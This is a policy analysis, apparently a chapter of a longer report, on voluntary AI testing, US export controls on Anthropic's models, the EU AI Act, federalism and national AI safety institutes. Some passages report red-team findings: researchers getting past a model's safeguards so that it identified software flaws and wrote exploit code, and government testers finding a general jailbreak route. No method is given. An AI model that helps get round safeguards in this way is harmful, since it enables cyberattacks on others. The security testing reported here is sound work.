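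Under the reported terms, both companies agreed to meet officials and exchange information, and Microsoft also agreed to work on testing methods. The reported terms don't require either company to hand over a particular model, delay a release or fix a fault that Singapore's testers find. Such memorandums usually aren't legally binding, and neither report mentions a penalty for a company that stops cooperating. Singapore's parliament could restrict what these companies sell in Singapore, but it has no practical way to make them hand over an unreleased model in California.

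### Kagan's adversarial legalism

In his 2001 book *Adversarial Legalism*, the political scientist Robert Kagan classified legal systems by how formal their procedures are and who controls them. Officials control a formal process in bureaucratic legalism, as when an inspector applies a detailed code, while the opposing parties and their lawyers control it in adversarial legalism. Kagan argued that the United States relies on adversarial legalism far more than other rich democracies because Americans want government to protect them from harm but distrust concentrated power. Congress therefore writes ambitious laws and lets private parties fight over them in court.

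Kagan valued this system for letting weak groups challenge powerful ones, but he found it slow, costly and unpredictable. In one of his examples, a plan to deepen Oakland's harbour for larger container ships stalled for years in disputes over where to dump the mud. *Regulatory Encounters* (2000), which he edited with Lee Axelrad, collects case studies of multinational companies regulated in both the United States and other rich countries. Following the same company across borders is a good way to separate the effect of a legal system from that of the company. The studies generally found that American regulation involved more detailed rules and higher legal costs, without consistently better protection for the public. There were few studies, and none was about AI.

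Adversarial legalism makes voluntary AI testing riskier for companies. In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand the other's relevant documents before trial. Suppose a tester finds that an agent reveals a customer's address in one conversation out of 500, and the company launches it anyway. If a burglar later uses the agent to find someone's house, the victim's lawyer can use the test report to show that the company knew about the fault. The federal rules of evidence generally stop the lawyer from using a later repair to prove negligence, but they don't exclude the test that revealed the fault.

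In the numerical example, suppose the report adds a 5 per cent chance of a $10 million judgment. This expected cost of $500,000 raises the full cost of testing to $800,000. Under the fast government, testing is now worthwhile only if the probability of a law is at least 50 per cent. Under the slow government, it isn't worthwhile even if a law is certain, because the law would cost the company only $400,000. Testing also prevents some lawsuits, since a company can repair the faults it finds, so it could raise or lower expected legal costs overall. Nobody appears to have measured this effect for AI.

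Legislators can reduce this risk. In 1993 Oregon began letting companies keep some of their own environmental audits out of court, and many other states later passed similar laws. The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed the secrecy and instead cut penalties for companies that reported and corrected their own violations. Either approach might replace the confidentiality that Singapore's pilot offered, although Oregon's would keep injured customers from learning what a company knew.

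American companies can also dispute an agency's power to make a rule. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of major economic and political significance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies might also bring a challenge on free-speech grounds. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, count as speech, but advises building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme.

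These doubts weaken the shadow of hierarchy. If a company thinks an agency has an even chance of making a rule and the rule has an even chance of surviving in court, it should plan for a 25 per cent chance of having to comply. The prospect of a lawsuit also makes both sides guarded. A company may hesitate to show officials an unfinished model if the officials might use what they see against it.

### The American framework and the withdrawal of two models

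The United States gained considerable influence over AI releases in 2026 without passing a new statute. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told officials to design a voluntary framework for frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. One clause states that the order's section on the framework does not authorize mandatory licensing. The Next Web reported that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of compulsory testing. Heath (2026) objected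 in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the US government issued an export-control directive requiring Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

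Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company later said that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government has not published its own evidence.

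Anthropic then trained a new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Mythos return to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company also promised to give officials expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power to help test them.

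OpenAI limited the release of its model GPT-5.6 on 26 June, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". In early July the administration reportedly cleared a broad launch. Conner cites these events in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, where he describes the export controls as an implicit threat to every later frontier model.

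The government finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. Secrecy made the voluntary programme harder to join. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports fears that companies outside the briefings would stay out because they knew too little about it. Some people in the industry even wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Kagan's account predicts distrust between companies and officials, but here executive discretion seems to have caused it more than litigation did.

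### A different threat doing some of the same work

The American episode is strong evidence against the narrow claim that voluntary testing needs a fast legislature. Congress passed no law, and the Commerce Department used existing powers, which took effect within hours. In the numerical example, a restriction that applied from the first day would cost the company $2 million over five years, so testing would be worthwhile at any probability above 15 per cent.

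The evidence still fits the broader claim that companies cooperate when they fear compulsion. OpenAI limited its release two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, and Anthropic offered more testing than before. The timing doesn't prove that fear was the reason. OpenAI described its limited release as part of its continuing engagement with the government, and may also have wanted to avoid releasing a dangerous model.

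The American threat was also poorly targeted. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and the government forced the model's withdrawal anyway. A threat encourages testing only if companies that test are less likely to be punished than those that don't, and even then the reduction in risk may be too small. Suppose testing costs a company $300,000 and lowers the chance of a restriction that would cost it $2 million from 40 to 35 per cent. Testing then saves the company only $100,000 on average, so it could reasonably decide to do the minimum. Anthropic did the opposite, perhaps because outside researchers had found the flaw, so refusing government tests would not have hidden it.

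No court has ruled on whether export controls can be used this way, because Anthropic complied. The company was already fighting the Defense Department in court over a separate security designation, so it wasn't simply unwilling to challenge the government. Repairing the safeguards was probably quicker than suing. Another company might sue and win, which would weaken the threat for every company.

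The controls also cut off foreign officials' access to Fable, along with everyone else's. Conner asks whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Singapore's agreements with American companies will depend partly on permission from the US government.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union took the slower route and passed a law first. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or order the company to withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is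 higher.

These powers are better targeted than the American export controls. The Act sets out what developers must do and when the Commission may evaluate a model, and companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. A company can therefore estimate how much cooperation will lower its risk. In June, Anthropic called for a similar process, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

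Europe also has a voluntary scheme backed by law. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that companies can follow to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, a year before the Commission could fine anyone. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, although the Act still applies to both. This pattern fits the shadow of hierarchy, and it shows that even a slow legislature can get companies to cooperate voluntarily as long as they believe its law will take effect on the set date. But the Act took more than five years to reach that point, and AI developers released several generations of models in the meantime.

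### Market access and reputation

Companies may also cooperate because it helps them sell their products. Anthropic announced its agreement with Singapore when it opened its office there. Koh reports that Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion investment round in the company in February, and that more than 1,500 officers at the government's technology agency use Anthropic's coding tool. Singapore ranks second among 121 countries in use of Anthropic's models relative to population. A friendly agreement that requires little of the company would make commercial sense even if Singapore's parliament were slow to pass laws.

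Microsoft's conduct also supports this explanation. It has signed similar agreements with the British and American testing institutes, although Congress passes laws far more slowly than Singapore's parliament. If companies cooperated mainly because a government could legislate quickly, Microsoft should have been less willing to sign with the American institute.

The American evidence is less clear. Anthropic had tested models with the government for nearly two years before the June order, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). None of this was a response to the export controls. But the White House abandoned a draft with compulsory testing only in May, and Anthropic's earlier work began under President Biden, whose 2023 order had placed some binding duties on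 AI companies. In both periods, companies were therefore under at least a faint shadow of hierarchy, the threat that government would impose binding rules.

Heritier's study of environmental agreements suggests that the two explanations may apply at different stages. A threat can bring companies into a programme, after which customers and competitors largely determine how well they perform. This makes public purchasing an attractive substitute in a country that cannot legislate quickly. A health ministry that buys AI could, without any new law, require suppliers to provide test results and deny contracts to those that refused. The ministry would have no such influence over a developer that sells only to private customers.

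A newer American promise could help separate the two explanations. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "morally binding" commitment that includes independent audits after meeting with Trump in September 2026. On 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), the companies and the president's AI task force set an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. Reputation alone could explain why a company hires an auditor. It would be a weaker explanation if companies let auditors publish damaging findings or delayed profitable products because of those findings, especially if they did so only while officials were threatening new restrictions.

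## Whether one national system works when powers are divided

A health ministry can use its purchasing budget to make suppliers test their AI only if it buys for the hospitals. In Singapore, one national government writes the AI guidance, controls the sandbox and can pass a law if companies ignore both. In a federation, a national body might run the testing laboratory while regional governments run the hospitals and schools.

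Optimists think a national agency could still supply the tools and train the testers, and let each regional government use them in its own services. Sceptics think the system works only under a single authority, because somebody has to make sure test results reach an official who can act on them.

No federation has run Singapore's AI regime, so the longest records come from two earlier exports, a contact-tracing app and an industrial park. Both are analogies, since neither involved AI testing, but in each case several governments had to run a system that Singapore had designed for a single government.

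### Australia's version of TraceTogether

Singapore released TraceTogether in March 2020 to find people who had spent time near someone with covid. Phones with the app recorded each other's Bluetooth signals, and users who tested positive could send those records to the health ministry. Five weeks later Australia's national government launched an app, COVIDSafe, using the protocol Singapore had published.

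In Australia, state health departments trace contacts. The national government built the contact-tracing app and stored its data, while state staff interviewed patients and told their contacts to stay at home.

In *The COVIDSafe app was designed to help contact tracers*, Vogt, Haire and colleagues (2022) studied 619 cases in New South Wales, the most populous state, between May and November 2020. The state's tracers had found about 25,300 close contacts of these cases. Only 22 per cent of the cases used the app. It flagged 205 people as close contacts, but just 79 of them were, and the tracers had already found 62 of those through interviews. The app therefore added 17 contacts, none of whom tested positive.

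COVIDSafe still existed in October 2020, with about 7.1 million people registered, but it hardly functioned. *Use of a digital contact tracing system in Singapore* (Chow, Lim and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation by Singapore's health ministry, makes TraceTogether look far more successful, but the two studies cover very different conditions.

| | COVIDSafe in New South Wales | TraceTogether in Singapore |
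|---|---|---|
| Period | May to November 2020 | August 2021 to February 2022 |
| Cases | 619 | 466,849 |
| Cases with the app or a token | 22% | 93% |
| Cases whose data reached the tracers | 15% | 49% |
| Compulsory for entry to some public places | No | Yes |
| Contacts that only the system found | 17 | Unknown |

Singapore had also handed out tokens, small Bluetooth devices for people without a suitable phone, and had linked the app and the tokens to SafeEntry, a system for checking in at shops, schools and workplaces.

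### How much of the difference was due to federalism

Divided powers made COVIDSafe harder to use. Abt Associates' *Evaluation of the Operation and Effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2021), which the national health department commissioned, reports that state tracers had to read names off a national website, compare them with their own lists and type any new ones into state systems. Automatic exchange would have required each state to show that it had adequate privacy protections, so tracers did the work by hand. Some estimated that this took up to two extra hours. In Singapore, uploads went to a central platform that also held patients' test results, and from September 2021 the platform could warn a contact without anyone making a phone call. Automatic warnings went out 9.8 hours sooner than those involving manual tracing.

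But copying by hand only delays the use of what an app has recorded, and COVIDSafe recorded very little. Tracers obtained app data for 92 of the 619 cases. A rough calculation suggests that if 22 per cent of those people's contacts also had the app, it could have recorded about 3 per cent of all close contacts, or roughly 830 people, but it found 79. Low uptake therefore explains much of the failure, but the app also missed about nine in ten of the contacts it could have recorded. Vogt and colleagues, using a different method, estimate that it missed 85 per cent.

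Many of these misses had technical causes. Apple restricted Bluetooth for apps running in the background, so iPhones often recorded nothing unless the app was open. The app also looked for people within 1.5 metres, whereas health officials counted anyone who had shared a closed room with a patient for more than two hours. Bluetooth passes through walls, so the app also flagged people in the next flat. In Queensland, tracers used laboratory records to reconstruct a queue at a covid testing site and concluded that the 17 or 18 people the app had flagged there were not at risk.

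TraceTogether had similar problems in Singapore, despite the country's centralized government. *Performance of Digital Contact Tracing Tools for COVID-19 Response in Singapore* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) compared it with wearable location tags in a hospital in May 2020. According to *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness*, the test involved 18 doctors, and TraceTogether detected none of the contacts that medical records confirmed, while the tags detected 97 per cent.

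Australia's uptake was also not unusually low for a voluntary app. Abt Associates put registrations at 28 per cent of the population by October 2020, compared with about 20 per cent in Singapore a month after TraceTogether's launch. Singapore's figure reached 78 per cent around the end of that year, after the government announced that people would need the app or a token to enter many public places. Australia's national parliament, by contrast, had made it an offence to require anyone to use COVIDSafe. That was a privacy decision that a centralized country could also have made.

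The epidemics were different too. New South Wales had between three and four of these cases a day, so its tracers could interview everyone and had little need for an app. Singapore had about 2,600 a day in the later period, when saving labour mattered much more. Other Australian states are of little help for comparison because Victoria was in lockdown for much of the period and Queensland had only 60 locally acquired cases in six months. *Digital contact tracing in Aotearoa New Zealand* warns that it is difficult to compare countries fairly because so many other health measures were in force at the same time.

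A comparison closer in time would be fairer, but Singapore has not published the necessary figure. In November 2020, its health ministry said in *TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2020) that TraceTogether had helped to identify about 25,000 close contacts, 160 of whom later tested positive. It did not say how many of them ordinary interviews would have missed. A member of parliament asked for that number in 2026, and the ministry answered in *Assessing TraceTogether's Contribution to COVID-19 Contact Tracing* (2026) that it had deleted the detailed records when it closed the programme. It put the total cost at about S$180 million, most of it for tokens. Australia, which adopted the app but not the tokens, had spent A$7.7 million on COVIDSafe by April 2021.

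Divided powers made COVIDSafe more laborious to use, but the app would probably have been almost as disappointing in a centralized Australia with the same privacy law and the same few infections. Somebody could also have noticed at the time that the transfer was incomplete, because state tracers wanted digital help with crowded venues more than with chance encounters. In one case, COVIDSafe data led them to a venue that a patient had not mentioned. They then identified 544 contacts from the venue's sign-in list, two of whom tested positive. Later interviews might have uncovered the venue anyway, but the app was most useful when tracers had a list to use alongside it.

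A national AI laboratory could repeat the tracers' experience if it sends its findings to state hospitals as long documents that staff must compare by hand with their purchasing records. Busy hospitals may stop reading them. The laboratory would do better to ask hospital staff what they need before designing the tests.

### The Suzhou Industrial Park

Singapore also exported its way of running a town. In 1994 China and Singapore agreed to build an industrial township in Suzhou, in Jiangsu province. Singapore offered China what both sides called "software", which Singapore's National Library Board (2015) describes as the country's model of industrial development and its experience of public administration.

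Officials from each side met every quarter to review the transfer. The transfer began with town planning and public works management, and later covered subjects such as environmental policy. Miao (2018), in *Parallelism and evolution in transnational policy transfer networks*, reports that more than 120 Singaporean managers worked there between 1994 and 2002 and that over 2,000 Chinese officials had taken training courses by 2012. A one-stop centre for businesses, modelled on Singapore's, opened in 1995. According to one later account, it handled 85 per cent of requests on the spot and the rest within five working days.

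China is not a federation, but its provinces and cities have considerable freedom in how they carry out policy. In 1990 Jiangsu province had begun its own industrial park on the other side of Suzhou, with the city's support. The province offered Singapore part of that site in 1992, but Singapore refused because it wanted undeveloped land. Suzhou's mayor, Zhang Xinsheng, then bypassed the provincial leaders and won Beijing's approval within days through a personal connection with the son of Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader. Provincial leaders resented this and took little part in the negotiations.

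The new park therefore had strong support from top leaders, but it competed with an older park nearby for the same foreign investors. The older park was politically easier to support because the province and city already had a stake in it. Miao cites earlier research by Alexius Pereira, according to which local officials deliberately confused investors by playing down the joint park's status. The national government had declared the project to be of national interest but found local politics hard to control.

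In June 1999 the two governments agreed to reverse the shareholding. The Chinese side's share rose from 35 to 65 per cent in 2001, and the province and city received larger stakes. Jiangsu then brought the two parks into a single plan. The joint park has been profitable since 2001, according to the National Library Board, and Miao describes it as one of China's top three industrial parks.

Thomas (2001), in *Institutional Innovation*, draws lessons about local context, presumed support and ownership from the park's early difficulties. The recovery fits the lesson about ownership, because it came once the governments around the park gained from its success. But the park became profitable in the same year the shares changed hands, which is rather soon for new incentives to explain the whole recovery. China also joined the World Trade Organization that December, and foreign investment grew strongly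 in the following years. No comparable park kept its old shareholding, so nobody can separate these causes.

It is also unclear how much of Singapore's administration survived. Miao finds that China learned most from practical matters such as infrastructure and planning. *The 'Singapore Fever' in China* (Lim and Horesh, 2016) argues that Singaporean policies "mutated" as Chinese officials adapted and sometimes resisted them. It cites the economic historian W. G. Huff, who doubted that other countries could reproduce Singapore's experience, partly because few governments could exercise as much control. Miao relies largely on 20 interviews from 2015, when the park's success may have affected how people remembered its troubles.

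Suzhou is better evidence than COVIDSafe that divided authority can damage an imported system, because the obstacle in Suzhou was a lower government with its own project and no reason to help. An AI agency could face the same problem if a state had already paid for a laboratory at its own university. Giving the state a share of the national programme's budget and credit might work better than an order from the national government, even where the national government has the power to give one.

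### American state laws and the attempts to override them

In the United States, several states have passed AI laws, but Congress has passed no general one, so there is no national system for states to join or resist. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. Texas has banned certain harmful uses of AI and created a regulatory sandbox, and Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans and housing.

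The US federal government has spent a year trying to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers these attempts through the objections of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that supports stronger state rules.

| Date | Federal step | What it could do to state laws |
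|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | An executive order creates a task force to sue states over AI laws and denies some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | Start lawsuits and apply financial pressure, but not cancel a law |
| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Nothing unless Congress acts |
| June 2026 | A draft House bill proposes to suspend state laws on AI development for three years | Override them if Congress passes it |
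| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comments on a statement that federal rules may displace laws like Colorado's | Give companies an argument in court |
| November 2026 | Representative Lori Trahan calls for a national minimum that stricter state laws could exceed | Replace only weaker laws if Congress passes it |

None of these steps had become a statute by early December 2026. An executive order can direct federal officials, but a state law stays in force until Congress or an agency authorized by Congress displaces it, or a court strikes it down. The president has considerable leverage over AI companies, but that leverage does not extend to state legislatures.

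Even without that authority, pressure may change a state's law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's law in court. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced it with one that mainly requires giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because the governor, Jared Polis, expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and legislators had already delayed it once.

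Under the June draft, national auditors would check the leading laboratories twice a year, and in exchange states would stop enforcing their own laws on AI development. Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed it together, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

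Trahan and Obernolte also sponsor a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers related to openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate the organisations that use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases.

Trahan's later proposal for a national minimum, or "floor", would give states more freedom to set their own rules. If the federal law required an audit every year, a state could require one every six months. A state law that required faster incident reports but fewer audits would be harder to deal with, since someone would have to judge whether it was stricter overall. Companies would also still face different rules in different states, which a single Singaporean-style lead agency is supposed to prevent.

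Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this could bring a federal standard but doesn't expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.

### What a national agency could not order

Even a statute would not give an American AI agency the authority that Singapore's government has over its public services. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down part of a gun law that made local police check handgun buyers' backgrounds. The court held that Congress can regulate gun dealers but can't force state and local officers to run a federal programme.

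Suppose a national agency wants every state hospital to run the tests in Singapore's starter kit before buying an AI agent. The agency can publish the kit and offer to train hospital staff. With authority from Congress, it can also require companies that sell agents across state lines to run the tests, but it cannot order a state's health department to run them on the agency's behalf.

Congress could offer states money on condition that they run the tests, as it did when it tied highway funds to the drinking age. But in 2012 the Supreme Court limited this power, ruling that Congress could not make states expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, by threatening to take away all their existing Medicaid money. A modest grant for AI testing would probably be lawful, but a state could turn it down. The agency might then have good results from 35 states and none from the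 other 15, which would be a serious gap if the untested hospitals had the weakest technical staff.

A national AI safety institute avoids much of this difficulty if it tests only developers' models, because it doesn't need a state's permission to test them. The constitutional limit matters most for applications in services that states run. Singapore's assurance pilot concentrated on applications, so its methods would run into that limit more often than model tests would.

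### National authorities under the EU's AI Act

The European Union has one AI law, the AI Act, but many bodies enforce it. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems the Act covers. Each of the 27 member states had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one authority to monitor products on the market and at least one to oversee the organisations that certify them. Many governments, including Germany's, missed the deadline.

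Whether a country was federal had little to do with how many authorities it chose. Ireland, a small, centralized state, named 15 authorities in 2025, most of them existing regulators, and planned a central office to coordinate them. Germany, a federation, planned to give the main role to a single body, the Federal Network Agency, which already regulated telecommunications and energy.

One advantage of Ireland's choice is that a medical regulator understands hospitals better than a new AI agency would. Singapore also leaves banks to its financial regulator. But some problems involve more than one regulator. If a hospital's chatbot reveals patients' addresses, the fault may lie in the general-purpose model, the software that connects it to medical records, or the hospital's own settings. The Commission, a product regulator and a data protection authority could each have part of the evidence.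 A coordinating office can arrange a meeting between them, but it can't use their legal powers.

EU law would limit how far a European government could copy IMDA to avoid this. Singapore's data protection commission is part of IMDA, which answers to a ministry, but the EU requires data protection authorities to be completely independent of government. The AI Act also requires those authorities, or equally independent bodies, to supervise high-risk AI in areas such as policing and border control. A government could still put most AI work under one agency and have the others cooperate with it, but it could not place them all under a single minister's direction.

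This limit applies to centralized France as much as to federal Germany. It exists because Europeans wanted some regulators to be able to investigate the government itself, so not every such barrier is a defect in the importing country.

### Whether division also helps

American judges and politicians often describe the states as laboratories, where one state can try a new rule and the others can copy it if it works or avoid it if it fails. Shipan and Volden's study of antismoking laws gives this some support, since cities appeared to learn from others in their state. A centralized country has only one policy at a time, so it must compare itself with its own past or with other countries.

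The states have not yet learned much of this kind from their experience with AI. Colorado replaced its 2024 law before it took effect, so nobody found out whether it reduced discrimination. New York's governor agreed to bring her state's law closer to California's before California's took effect. She may have had good reasons, including making compliance easier for companies that operate in both states, but California's law had not yet produced any results for her to respond to.

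Laws on the largest developers are also poor experiments, because there are only a few such companies and they sell the same models everywhere. If California makes a developer publish a safety plan, people in Ohio can read it too, and any change to the model reaches both states. Researchers would have no unaffected group to compare with California.

Rules for organisations that use AI are much better suited to state experiments. One state could require its hospitals to test transcription software every month, and another only when they buy it. Researchers could then compare how often mistakes reached patients' records, preferably with figures from before either rule began. The FRONTIER Act would leave room for this kind of experiment while limiting the other, which is a better division of labour than the executive order's. The results would be useful only if states measured errors the same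 way, and a national agency could help by supplying a common test.

Rivalry can also spread good practice. Miao reports that the older park in Suzhou picked up some of the joint park's methods by being close to it. But the competition also weakened investors' confidence and strained relations between the two governments. Miao leaves open whether one network or several would have served the transfer better.

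COVIDSafe suggests another benefit of dividing powers, which is that a government that didn't build a system can help evaluate it. The university researchers who evaluated the app in New South Wales worked with a state health ministry that had to use it but had not built it. They counted how many contacts only the app had found, and published a result that embarrassed the national government. In Singapore, the ministry that ran TraceTogether also evaluated it, and deleted the records needed to make the same count. A federation that imports an AI testing regime could use this advantage deliberately by letting the states that receive the national laboratory's findings publish how many faults they would otherwise have missed.

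## Whether copied AI safety institutes do the same work

Several federations have copied a small kind of institution, the AI safety institute. Governments in Europe, Asia, North America and Australia have founded such institutes since 2023. Because they work on AI, they are more relevant evidence than a contact-tracing app or an industrial park, though most are very young.

The model for AI safety institutes came from Britain, which is centralized but not small. It has nearly 70 million people, and its national government can run a testing laboratory without the consent of regional governments. Singapore is both small and centralized. If these institutes worked only where all the important people knew each other, Britain's should have struggled. If centralization were what mattered, Japan's institute should do about as well as Britain's, and those in the United States, Canada, India and Australia,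 which are all federations, should do worse.

### The design that spread from Britain

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, with £100 million in initial funding. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, when it hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024.

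*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the three first-wave institutes as technical government bodies that worked on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. They mainly did evaluations, but they also researched how to test models, helped develop standards, and cooperated with companies and other governments.

By October 2024, Araujo and colleagues had counted seven jurisdictions with something similar to the British AI safety institute, but some of the newer bodies resembled it only loosely. The European Union's AI Office was a regulator, Singapore had given new duties to an existing research centre, and Canada had published too little for outsiders to tell what its institute would do.

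The first copies appeared too early for anyone to have learned from the original's results. Britain's taskforce was about seven months old when the United States announced its own version. Governments were more likely imitating Britain, partly because they wanted something to announce at a series of summits. This does not show that the copies would fail, since a government can copy a good design for poor reasons.

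Critics had already complained that the institutes were too close to the companies they tested. That closeness is hard to avoid when an institute has no legal powers. It can test an unreleased model only if the developer shares it, and testers who embarrass a company may not get its next model.

### Six national institutes in December 2026

| Country | Legal basis | Budget | Staff | Access to unreleased models | Published evaluations | Releases changed as a result |
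|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Government body without regulatory powers | Roughly $80–90 million a year | Over 100 technical staff | Yes, if developers agree | Yes | Developers changed safeguards; no delay known |
| United States | Unit of the Commerce Department, not set up by statute | $11 million in 2026, plus a loan | Less than a third of Britain's | Yes, if developers agree | Yes, but mostly of Chinese models since June 2026 | Developers changed safeguards and repaired a product; no delay known |
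| Japan | Part of a government technology agency | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Guides to testing; a share in joint tests | Unknown |
| Canada | Federal government programme | C$50 million over five years | Unknown | Unknown | A share in joint tests | Unknown |
| India | Part of the national AI programme | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Australia | Part of the federal industry department | A$29.9 million to set it up | Unknown | Unknown | A share in joint tests, before the institute opened | Unknown |

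An "unknown" in the table is an open question and should not count as a "no".

Two comparisons with American funding suggest that the British institute's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure, which implies about $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a two-year government loan to reach about $15 million for the American body, and reports that the British one has almost six times as much, which implies a little under $90 million.

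### What the British institute does with its access

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and directed it towards crime and national security, but it kept testing models. DSIT, the science and technology department that housed it, reported in its 2025–26 accounts that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and published its first report on trends in frontier AI. The institute has over 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

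The British institute's work has probably changed some products. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that testers from the British and American institutes had found a general way past its safeguards, and that it had restructured them in response. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable in 2026 listed several vulnerabilities that British testers had found.

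This is better evidence of an effect than exists for any of Singapore's programmes. But it comes from the developers, who look responsible when they credit a government tester, and their own staff might have found the same faults. Nobody has published a case in which a developer delayed a release because of a British test.

The institute also has influence inside government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer. On 12 October 2026 the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre joined in announcing the measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and his office published the letter the next day.

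The British institute's access to new models is fragile. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it new models until the US government had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) quotes an American official's reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers. According to an 11 October report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the administration had dropped the request.

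Conner asked whether Washington might stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The interruption was short, but it showed that Washington can at least ask them to wait, and Anthropic appears to have complied. Britain's centralized government could do little about this. Even a law requiring developers to submit models before selling them in Britain might only drive some of them away.

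British ministers have not decided whether to pass such a law. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. If the institute became a regulator, it could insist on seeing models, but developers might then show it only what the law required.

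### The American institute after the change of government

The American institute began with $10 million and about a dozen staff. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it early access to their models. It tested one model from each company jointly with the British institute before the models were released, and published the results before the end of that year.

President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the US institute was absent from the international AI summit in Paris the following month. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan to rename it. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk. The institute had never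 had the power to limit innovators, and FedScoop found its main role mostly unchanged.

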